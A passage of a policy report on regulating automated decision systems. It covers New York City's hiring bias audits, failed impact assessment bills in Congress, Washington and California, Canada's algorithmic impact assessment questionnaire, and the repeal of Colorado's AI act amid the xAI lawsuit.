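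Employers therefore do publish some unfavourable results, but selective publication is still plausible, given the auditors' accounts of audits that clients never posted. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took its audit down before the students began searching. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

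All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex, where the groups are smaller. None came from comparing men with women. A lawyer might allow an employer to publish a low ratio that it could blame on a small sample, and advise against publishing a large gap between men and women. But small groups also produce extreme ratios by chance, so the pattern does not settle whether employers withheld results. Of the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% showed a non-white group below four-fifths of the white rate, and the researchers found no clear pattern in the other 59%.

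Their public dataset would allow a partial test of whether employers withhold bad results. If they do, the 12 reports from 2023 without a follow-up should have had worse ratios than the 13 with one. The test would miss audits that employers never posted.

### Independent of whom, with access to what

Auditors needed no qualifications, and the people Groves and colleagues interviewed had backgrounds in statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. Some prepared companies for an audit, some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, others advised on reducing bias, and a few certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Two of those who prepared companies refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should be an independent authority who gives no advice.

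Employers choose and pay their auditors, and many of the auditors interviewed had audited companies they already worked with. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Another argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. That may be true, but an auditor who hopes to sell a client further services has a reason not to upset it.

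The published conclusions do little to ease this worry. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor who marked tools as having "passed" various standards, even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. A second auditor graded a tool green, yellow or red using only test data, and every result was green. Since employers decide what to publish, we cannot tell whether these auditors ever gave bad marks.

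Auditors can also have trouble getting data. The required ratios need only counts of applicants, so an auditor can calculate them without examining the software, but the vendor often holds the necessary records. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) write in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets, and that job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data they have no obligation to share. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

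Sharma and Molamohammadi also question whether auditing one tool at a time makes sense. A hiring system may combine one company's résumé parser with another's ranking algorithm and a cutoff that the employer sets. Each part can look fair on its own while the combination discriminates. Suppose that women advance at 90% of the men's rate at each of three stages. Every stage is above the four-fifths threshold, but the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below it. The gap may go unnoticed because each company sees only its own stage. Even if someone finds it, the employer and the vendors cannot change each other's parts of the system.

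Their study reviews existing research and three laws but doesn't measure any products, so it explains how such gaps can arise but not how common they are. They recommend auditing the whole system at least every quarter and after each vendor update, because a yearly audit can be out of date within weeks. That would be expensive for a small employer. Requiring vendors to supply data and test their own updates would probably cost less in total, since one vendor may serve hundreds of employers.

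Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like on a tool through a connection that doesn't reveal its confidential parameters. This would protect most trade secrets, and an auditor could still change one detail of a résumé and see whether the score changes. New York's first algorithm bill would have let the public test benefit formulas in a similar way.

### What auditors value in the law

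Most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed approved of the law's purpose, though they agreed that it did not work very well. One defended it by saying that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". One compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief: they first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Other clients had argued that they could not be biased because they did not collect data on race or sex, and the audit at least gave them a reason to check. *Null Compliance* similarly suggests that the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers stop and discuss whether they need such tools.

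Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, call the law an important step towards standard independent audits. They benefit from mandatory audits because they work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for complying with the law, and this makes their criticism of the city's metric more credible. That metric, the impact ratio, compares how often groups advance without accounting for whether the applicants were qualified, so equal ratios do not show that a tool judged anybody accurately. It also does not measure who gets hired, because people make further decisions after the software has finished. Lam and colleagues (2024), who have published audits under the law, agree in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that a purely mathematical view of bias is insufficient.

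Another auditor objected to the choice of reference group. In a traditional analysis, the auditor decides beforehand which groups to protect. Under the city's rule, the auditor compares each group with whichever group has the highest rate, which can be a tiny one. In the department's own "culture fit" example, a group of four people shares the top rate. Auditors also applied this part of the formula inconsistently. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if every comparison is with the highest group.

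Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the 2% exclusion because it removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. But the ratios for such small groups are often little more than noise, and the rule already requires the underlying numbers. It would be enough for auditors to publish those numbers consistently, with a warning about the sample size. Their proposal to limit the data to the last 12 months and to hiring in New York is stronger, because some of the 2024 audits appeared to reuse the previous year's data.

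Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations that cover more of the process. Employers would have to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and explain who reviews the results and what they do about them. The agency would publish all audits in one place, in a standard machine-readable format. Old audits would stay online. Auditors would cover more characteristics, such as disability, pregnancy and age, and calculate how much the missing applicants could change each ratio. They would also follow published guidelines when declaring that a tool has passed. The researchers concede that much of this would be difficult, partly because experts still disagree about how to audit algorithms.

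Even a perfect template would depend on honest data from the company under audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino therefore propose that regulators fully test a small random sample of audited tools, running the software alongside its developers and auditors. Regulators could afford these checks because there would be few of them, and any employer or vendor that had supplied hand-picked records would risk being caught.

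## Impact assessments: the state and federal bills that did not pass

An impact assessment answers in writing questions that New York's bias audits do not cover, such as why an employer bought a tool, what the tool replaced, and how a rejected applicant can get a mistake corrected. It is written both before a system goes into use and while it runs. Since 2019, members of Congress and of the Washington State and California legislatures have introduced bills to require these assessments from companies or agencies, but none had become law as of December 2026. Colorado enacted a law with this requirement but repealed it before it took effect.

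### The federal bill, step by step

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is the most detailed of these bills. The 2025 text, published by the U.S. Congress, applies to companies under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) jurisdiction that use automated decision systems in critical decisions about consumers, such as those on housing, jobs or health care. PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) gives size thresholds of $50 million in average annual receipts or $250 million in equity value, though a smaller company can also qualify if it handles enough people's data. The size thresholds are a tenth as high for developers that supply such systems.

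The FTC has no jurisdiction over banks, so a mortgage company would have to assess the score it uses on borrowers, while a bank using the same score would not. The bill also does not cover government agencies, so it would not have applied to Michigan's fraud detection system or Arkansas's home-care formula.

Suppose a large mortgage company wants to replace its loan officers' judgement with a score. Under the bill it would have to:

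1. describe how its loan officers decide now, what goes wrong, and why a score would be better
2. consult people with a stake in the system, such as employees and borrowers' advocates, and record what they recommended
3. test the score's accuracy and privacy risks, and compare how well it works for people of different races, sexes, ages and so on
4. document the data behind the score and where it came from
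5. examine whether borrowers can find out about the score, contest it, correct it or opt out
6. identify likely serious harms and try to remove or reduce them
7. record any of these steps that it could not complete, with the reason

The company would keep the full assessment and send the FTC a summary report before it started using the score and every year after that. According to Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, the summary would have to include the company's steps to reduce harm and the requirements it found infeasible. The FTC would publish an annual report on the summaries it received and run a searchable public repository containing a limited part of each one. A borrower could look up the mortgage company there, see that it used a score, and find out how to contest a decision.

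The seventh step is sensible because many companies do not know their customers' race, and a rule that ignored this would encourage them to guess. It also gives the FTC a written explanation to check. But the mortgage company would still decide for itself whether its score counted as part of a critical decision, so the repository would be open to the same null compliance as New York's audits.

The first version, from 2019, was weaker because it let companies choose whether to publish anything. The sponsors added the reports and the repository in 2022, but neither change brought the bill closer to passing.

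| Congress | Bills | Introduced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–2020) | S. 1108, H.R. 2231 | April 2019 | No committee vote |
| 117th (2021–2022) | S. 3572, H.R. 6580 | February 2022 | No committee vote |
| 118th (2023–2024) | S. 2892, H.R. 5628 | September 2023 | No committee vote |
| 119th (2025–2026) | S. 2164, H.R. 5511 | June and September 2025 | In committee |

Wyden's 2025 Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee the day he introduced it and has not moved since, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). LegiScan lists 31 sponsors for the House version, all Democrats. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts in its last weeks. The Republican majority explains the latest failure fairly well, but Democrats did not bring the bill to a vote in 2022 either, when they narrowly controlled both chambers.

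The bill also has a section stating that it does not preempt state law. That protects stronger state rules, but companies hoping for a single national standard would gain nothing from supporting the bill.

### Washington: cities object to the work

Washington State's legislators, by contrast, proposed regulating only public agencies. Senator Bob Hasegawa, a Seattle Democrat, introduced SB 5527 in 2019, and House members introduced a companion bill, HB 1655. The Senate bill would have set minimum requirements for agencies' systems and directed the state's chief privacy officer to write rules for buying and using them. A person injured by a serious violation could have asked a court to order the agency to comply, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report*. Neither bill reached the other chamber.

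Hasegawa tried again in 2021 with SB 5116. The bill would have required agencies to write an "algorithmic accountability report", in effect an impact assessment. EPIC (2021) testified in favour because the public would learn about a system, and somebody would have to approve it, before an agency acquired it. According to the findings in the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5116* (2021), vendors may insist on contract terms that "undermine government transparency and accountability". New York's officials had used similar contracts as an argument against disclosure.

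Some supporters worried about the drafting. Sampath (2021), an analyst at Consumer Reports, warned that the definition could stop agencies from using simple calculations to allocate resources, and suggested limiting it to machine learning that nobody can explain. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021) praised the bill's aims but wrote that the specifics "are critical and raise complex issues". The Senate's government committee approved a revised version on February 5, 2021, and sent it to Ways and Means, the budget committee.

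The bill stayed there, and the legislature used the budget to set up a workgroup under the state's technology agency, WaTech. WaTech's *ADS Workgroup Charter* (2021) gave the workgroup until December 1, 2021 to recommend changes in law and policy. The workgroup also had to test its recommendations against a system that an agency was using. New York's task force had spent most of its 18 months trying to get access to such systems.

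The workgroup delivered its report on the due date. The report found that state agencies used "a large number and range" of automated decision systems and that nobody had audited some of them for bias, as quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state*. That article, by a supporter of regulation, describes the outcome as a consensus on a path forward. But notes on an October 2021 discussion, published by WaTech (2023), record a suggestion that the report highlight the "lack of consensus on findings, bias, or specific definitions". Both accounts may be right, because members could have agreed on a procedure for reviewing systems without agreeing on what to call biased.

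The legislature therefore already had its study when the bill came back in January 2022. A proposed new version covered only calculations behind government decisions that cause a resident or business to be treated differently, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report* for Ways and Means. This version was still broad, but it would have excluded many routine office calculations.

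Cities opposed it anyway. The Association of Washington Cities (2022) objected to the staff time needed to review existing systems, the possible cost of future ones, and the unfunded reporting requirement. It also complained that a state agency would make rules for local governments without their input, and that the bill expanded civil liability. Ways and Means scheduled a committee vote for February 7, 2022, but then took no action, according to BillTrack50.

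The committee did not have to give a reason, and the record contains none. Cost is the most likely reason, because the bill died in the budget committee and the cities' first three objections were about money or staff. Hasegawa sponsored another version, SB 5356, in 2023, which also did not become law. The Association of Washington Cities' *Wait, what does this bill do?* (2023) described it as a familiar bill and asked members how they used such software.

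### California's first three attempts

California began with state purchasing. AB 13 of 2021, by Assemblymember Ed Chau, would have required companies bidding to supply the state with high-risk automated decision systems to submit an impact assessment with their bids. It passed the Assembly but did not pass the Senate.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from the San Francisco Bay Area, then extended the idea to the private sector. Her 2023 bill, AB 331, would have required both developers and deployers to assess tools used in important decisions, and let people sue a deployer whose tool had discriminated against them. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost, held the bill that May. Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, left enforcement to public officials and passed the Assembly.

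AB 2930 was still pending as the session neared its end. Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024) counted ten privacy and AI bills under consideration in the last week of August. That week, senators narrowed AB 2930 to decisions about employment, removing housing, health care and lending. The bill went to the inactive file without a final vote. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, listed the bill's failure among its "major policy wins", along with the veto of SB 1047, an early frontier AI bill.

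The District of Columbia's Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, which Attorney General Karl Racine proposed in December 2021, went further in some respects. It would have required yearly audits and reports to his office and given individuals the right to sue. The bill had a public hearing in 2022 but lapsed at the end of the council's term. A version introduced in 2023 lapsed the same way.

### AB 1018: the assessment disappears

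Bauer-Kahan's third bill, AB 1018, got the furthest. The version of September 2025, as summarised in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025), divided the work between the two parties:

- Developers would assess a system before release and every year after that. The assessment would cover its expected uses and performance and any unequal effects on different groups.
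- Deployers would notify people before and after a decision, and let them correct wrong information and appeal.

Under the bill, officials could have sought up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general could have demanded an unredacted copy of any assessment within 30 days, but the copy would have been exempt from the state's public records law. A rejected tenant would have learned that a landlord used a scoring system, but only the developer, its customers and the state would have had the developer's evidence about the system. The bill would have made less information public than the federal one, though it would have given individuals more.

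Bauer-Kahan's bill passed the Assembly 50–16 and then cleared two Senate committees. A week before the 2025 session ended, she accepted amendments that exempted generative AI systems and eased the rules on keeping documents. Other late changes put off independent audits until 2030, according to CalMatters (2025). She paused the bill a week later, saying she wanted time to get it right.

More than 70 organisations had opposed it. CalMatters reports their stated reasons:

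- Hospitals, the health care provider Kaiser Permanente and the medical software company Epic argued that the bill would raise costs and hurt patient care.
- TechNet, whose members include Apple, Google and Nvidia, ran video ads that warned of lost job growth.
- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to costs outside California.
- The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, said judges might lose their pretrial risk scores.

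Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, said she had never seen so many lobbyists try to kill an AI bill. She still believed that it could have passed, and that it was paused for negotiations with Governor Gavin Newsom. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay more to the industry. Because the Senate never voted, nobody can check whether the bill had enough votes. Gordon's explanation about the governor gained some support the next month, when Newsom vetoed SB 7, a narrower bill on automated decisions about workers. CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* (2025) reports that he found SB 7's approach overly broad.

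AB 1018 came back on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended, without its impact assessments. According to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the bill also dropped third-party audits and no longer covered several uses in education. Most of the remaining rights applied only after an "adverse outcome", such as a denial.

The August 28 text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), required developers to do little more than give deployers instructions and technical information. It excluded spreadsheets by name and no longer listed criminal justice among the covered decisions. Deployers could give advance notice through a general statement on a website. The business council called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed because companies would still face a new set of state-specific rules and possible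 lawsuits by officials.

California requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so the August 28 amendments pushed any vote to August 31, the last day. The Assembly would also have had to approve the Senate's changes that day. The bill's history on FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* ends on August 30, with the bill ready for a floor vote. The California State Assembly's 22-page *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) for August 31 does not list it.

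### What California passed instead

The legislature approved more than 20 AI bills in 2026. Miller (2026), in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*, describes them as restricting particular sectors instead of regulating AI broadly. The bill closest to AB 1018 is SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom signed on September 30. It prohibits employers from relying solely on automated decision systems to discipline or fire people, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

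Illinois's reporting duty and SB 947 both depend on the word "solely", but SB 947 has a second rule for employers that rely *primarily* on a system. They must have a person corroborate the result and must notify the worker (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, 2026). The law takes effect in July 2027. CalChamber had opposed this bill too, over its "overly broad definitions", so that objection alone does not stop a bill from passing in California. SB 947 covers a few acts by employers and does not require anyone to test the software.

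Two other new California laws set up a state registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) and have a state agency write requirements for independent organisations that assess AI risks (SB 813). Both let companies decide whether to hire one, so California will still have no general duty to use auditors. New York City has such a duty but does not keep a register of auditors.

### Who produced the cost estimates

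The best evidence on cost comes from the Senate's analysis of the 2025 version of AB 1018. The two main enforcers, the state's Justice and Civil Rights departments, together estimated less than $5 million a year. Estimates were much higher for public bodies that would have had to comply. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that. Costs to local agencies could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the Judicial Council estimated up to $300 million.

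Part of the courts' estimate covered the possible loss of risk-scoring tools. Universities, nonprofits and the state of Virginia developed some of the tools that California judges use, and according to the analysis, they were unlikely to write assessments for a product that earns them little or nothing. This is a flaw in a rule that puts the whole duty on the developer. Legislators could have let a state agency assess such tools or paid the developers to do it.

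Other estimates depended on how an agency read the definition. The State Water Board complained that the bill could cover Excel workbooks and estimated its costs at millions of dollars a year. The corrections department reported that it used no platforms it considered automated decision systems, although it uses COMPAS, according to the same entry in the analysis.

California already had a law requiring an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, and AB 1018 took its definition of such systems from existing law. CalMatters reports that the Department of Technology concluded in May 2025 that state agencies used none. This does not contradict the estimates from courts and counties, which the inventory did not cover, but it is much harder to reconcile with the Water Board's. An agency has reason to read a definition broadly when estimating a bill's cost and narrowly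 when reporting its own systems, and legislators had no independent list to check either answer against.

### Why the bills failed

MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* (2025) counted 1,093 AI bills of every kind across the 50 states during the 2025 sessions. The total shows how crowded the field had become but not how often impact assessment bills passed, so the histories of individual bills are more useful.

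| Bill | Who would write the assessment | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5116 (2021–2022) | Public agencies | Senate budget committee |
| California AB 13 (2021) | Companies bidding for state contracts | Senate |
| California AB 331 (2023) | Developers and deployers | Assembly Appropriations Committee |
| California AB 2930 (2024) | Developers and deployers | Senate floor, no vote |
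| California AB 1018 (2025) | Developers | Senate floor, no vote |
| California AB 1018 (2026) | Nobody; duty removed | Senate floor, no vote |

Spending committees stopped SB 5116, AB 331 and SB 1248, the last a 2026 California bill on state agencies' automated decision systems. LegiScan's *State agencies* (2026) records that one committee approved the bill 9–0 in April and that the Appropriations Committee held it in May. No one on that committee has to respond publicly to the agencies' figures.

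Industry lobbying probably stalled AB 1018 in 2025, when the bill's author paused it to continue talks with opponents and the governor. But lobbying by industry cannot explain all the failures, because the documented opposition in Washington came from cities. Companies and cities both complained about workload and liability, and a small city that has to review all its software has a better case than a large technology company.

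The breadth of the definitions was a real drafting problem, since supporters such as Sampath raised it as well as opponents. But narrowing them won little support. The Orange County Business Council opposed AB 1018 even after the bill had dropped spreadsheets, audits and assessments, which suggests that some opponents wanted no bill at all. Removing private lawsuits did not help much either. Cities objected to the liability in Washington's bills, which let injured people sue, but businesses also objected when AB 1018 allowed only public officials to sue.

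Vendor secrecy mattered less than it had in New York in 2017, because Bauer-Kahan had conceded that developers could redact trade secrets and that the public would not see the assessments.

AB 1018 finally failed in 2026 for lack of time, which also contributed to the failure of AB 2930. Time ran short partly because of the other causes, since each late amendment was meant to satisfy somebody and used up days that a bill needed for a vote. The sponsors could have proposed a shorter assessment from the start, with more questions for riskier systems. Canada's government had been using an assessment of this kind since 2019.

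### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that federal departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for departments, did not need a vote in Parliament to issue it. The directive covers decisions that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only support such a decision, so the directive applies even when an official makes the final decision.

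The department fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. An earlier version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The risk questions cover topics such as the type of decision, the algorithm, the data and the effect on people. Each answer carries points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score.

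| Level | Share of maximum score | Who may make the final decision | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | The system | General explanation of how the system works |
| II | 26–50% | The system | Review by an outside expert; explanation of a refusal on request |
| III | 51–75% | A person | Review by an outside expert; explanation with every refusal; approval by the head of the department |
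| IV | 76–100% | A person | More extensive expert review; explanation with every refusal; approval by the Treasury Board |

Suppose a department builds a system to decide benefit applications, and the department's answers score 110 of 200 risk points. That is 55%, or Level III, so an official must make each final decision. If the department also has strong safeguards, such as bias testing and a good appeals process, the tool subtracts 15% of the 110 points. The score falls to 93.5, or about 47%, which is Level II, and the system may then make decisions on its own. The reduction rewards good preparation, but it also lets a department's own answers about its safeguards remove the requirement for an official to make the final decision, which is the most important safeguard in the directive.

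The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the results of their impact assessments before a system goes into production and to update them when its function or scope changes. None of the American bills produced published assessments that outsiders could read. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) names the employment and transportation agencies, the veterans' department and the federal police among those that have assessed their systems. By 2024, however, departments had published at most a few dozen assessments, a small number for a national government after five years.

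Some of the shortfall is lawful, because the directive does not apply to every federal organisation and exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department changes them significantly. Some of it may be unlawful, so Canada has some null compliance too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists scope, periodic review and the timing of publication among the directive's problems.

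The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes two proposed fixes. The directive would cover more organisations, and a senior official would have to approve each assessment before publication. That approval would make a named person accountable for any claim that the safeguards were strong enough to qualify for the discount.

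## A general duty of care: Colorado's act, repealed before it took effect

Colorado is the only state to have enacted a general impact assessment requirement like the ones that failed in Congress, Washington State and California. Its act, SB 24-205, also imposed a broad duty to keep software from discriminating. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the act as the broadest that any state had passed. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, and signed its repeal almost exactly two years later, before any company had to comply.

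### Reasonable care, and how to show it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or are a "substantial factor" in one. These decisions concerned education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the result. New York City's much narrower test covers only one of the two employers in the earlier résumé example. Colorado's act would have covered both, because a better score from the software would have got the applicant an interview at either.

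The act would have required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group. Reasonable care is the standard of ordinary negligence law, where a court asks what a careful company would have done in the same position. It adapts to tools that legislators have never seen, but a company can't be sure it was careful enough until a court rules.

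The act reduced this uncertainty by listing steps and rewarding companies that followed them. Suppose a landlord with 300 employees screens rental applicants with a vendor's score. The main steps would have been to:

- run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- assess the score's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination every year, and again after a substantial modification
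- tell applicants about the score before making a decision
- give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible
- tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the score had caused discrimination

If the attorney general had sued a landlord that had completed the steps the act required, the court would have applied a rebuttable presumption that the landlord had used reasonable care. The attorney general could have rebutted it, perhaps by showing that the landlord had ignored a serious gap found in its own assessment. Skipping a required step would itself have been a violation, and completing them all would also have given companies some protection against the open-ended duty of care.

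The presumption of reasonable care was awkwardly worded. A company qualified for it by complying with "this section", but that section also contained the duty of reasonable care, so on a literal reading a company had to prove its care before a court would presume it. The company also had to follow any rules the attorney general wrote, but he never wrote any.

The act also gave a defence to companies that discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. This gave companies a better reason to look for problems than New York City's audit law does. But the defence and the presumption both applied only against the attorney general, so a rejected tenant could still have sued under civil rights law without having to overcome either.

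Only the attorney general could have enforced the act. He could have demanded a company's assessment, but no one else could have obtained it under the state's open records law. The public would have had short summaries on company websites, and a landlord that decided its score was not a substantial factor would have posted nothing. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the risk programme and the assessment under certain conditions. One condition was that they give consumers any assessment the developer had supplied, so a small landlord's applicants might have read an assessment that a large landlord's applicants could not.

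### Two years of second thoughts

*Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (Forman, Glasser and Shah, 2024) reports that Polis signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it. He worried that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation. On June 13, 2024, less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it.

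Lawmakers did not manage to fix the act in 2025. Rodriguez introduced an amending bill in the last two weeks of the regular session, and a committee shelved it. That May, Polis, Weiser and four other leading Democrats asked the legislature to delay the act until January 2027. Polis called a special session in August, partly to fix the act, but lawmakers could agree only to delay its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) recounts. Weiser said in August that the law was "really problematic".

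Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in February 2025. Like Colorado's act, it required reasonable care, risk programmes and impact assessments, and the attorney general would have enforced it. It was narrower, covering only systems whose output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025, arguing that existing discrimination and privacy laws already protected consumers and that the bill would burden small firms and startups most. Youngkin, a Republican, and Polis, a Democrat, had similar economic concerns, but Polis signed his bill hoping lawmakers would improve it. The veto left Colorado alone with this kind of law, which made the complaint about a patchwork of state laws more persuasive.

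On March 17, 2026, a work group that Polis had convened proposed a replacement. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), the proposal would have removed many of the act's heavier duties and focused on transparency and notice. No legislator had introduced a bill based on it when an opponent first challenged the act in court three weeks later.

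### xAI's free-speech argument

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Grok's answers are speech and that the choices behind them belong to the company. The act would have made xAI guard against outputs that disfavour protected groups, while exempting some efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI concluded that it would have to train Grok to treat one kind of discrimination as bad and another as good, and so to adopt the state's opinion on a contested subject. It also objected to having to publish statements about how it managed these risks.

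Colorado never filed an answer, but the text of the act supports several replies to xAI. The act regulated decisions, and it excluded chatbots that only answer questions if their use policies banned "discriminatory or harmful" content. xAI pointed out that personnel departments can screen résumés with Grok, which would bring it back under the act. But people can already use discrimination law to challenge a ranking that unlawfully denies them interviews, and it would be unusual to defend the ranking as speech. xAI's duty of care also covered only Grok's "intended and contracted uses".

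The exclusion for chatbots also gives xAI a decent counterargument, because a company had to restrict what its chatbot could write to qualify. A separate clause of the act stated that it imposed no duty that would infringe free speech, but this would have done little to help a company work out which duties it could ignore. The required public statements would probably have been the hardest part to defend, since they made companies speak. In a similar case, a California judge declined to block that state's law on disclosing training data, reportedly because xAI had not shown a threat to its trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025). That reasoning makes the ruling only loosely relevant to Colorado.

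xAI also claimed that the act was too vague and regulated conduct outside Colorado. The complaint about vagueness was fair in part, because the act left many details to rules that did not exist.

### The Justice Department's equal-protection argument

On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The move was part of a wider federal campaign against such laws. The department argued that the act itself violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said deployers would have to monitor results by group and, because gaps between groups are inevitable, those afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the gaps disappeared, "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v.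 Weiser*, 2026).

The act did not require equal results, however. It covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact, and a company could earn the presumption of reasonable care while some gaps remained. Employers have also faced similar pressure for decades under the federal four-fifths rule. The department's argument is more convincing as a prediction of how cautious companies would behave. A landlord that cannot tell whether a gap is unlawful might well change scores by race, which could itself be illegal.

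The exemption for diversity was narrower than its critics suggested. It applied to systems used solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress discrimination, but the introduction to xAI's complaint omits the quoted words. An employer that used AI to advertise jobs at more colleges would have qualified. An employer that added points to applicants' scores because of their race probably would not have, and other civil rights laws would still have applied to it. Legislators could have deleted the exemption with little effect, since advertising more widely rarely disfavours anybody, and doing so would have removed the provision that both lawsuits could most easily attack.

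### An order that outlived the act

No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. On the day the Justice Department intervened, all three parties asked the court to pause the case. According to their motion, quoted in StateScoop (2026), Weiser did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the act until the rules were finished.

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on April 27 (*Minute Order*, 2026). His order bars Weiser from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI must make within 28 days of the state's final rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and nothing in it limits the protection to xAI. Read literally, it therefore prevents Weiser from penalizing any company for violating the new law before the court has ruled.

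The new law dropped many of the provisions that xAI had challenged, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that some or all of the claims may now be moot. xAI could still object to the remaining disclosures, but it has less reason to, because the new law excludes chatbots that are not marketed for consequential decisions and whose use policies prohibit that use. The order does not specify what happens if xAI never files its request. As of mid-November, the docket showed no substantive activity since April.

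### Old duties and new ones

Rodriguez also sponsored SB 26-189, which legislators introduced on May 1, 2026. Polis signed it on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table compares the old act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
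| Risk management programme | Deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year | Removed; companies keep compliance records for three years |
| Reporting discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, and how the system contributed | The decision and the system's role in it, within 30 days |
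| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

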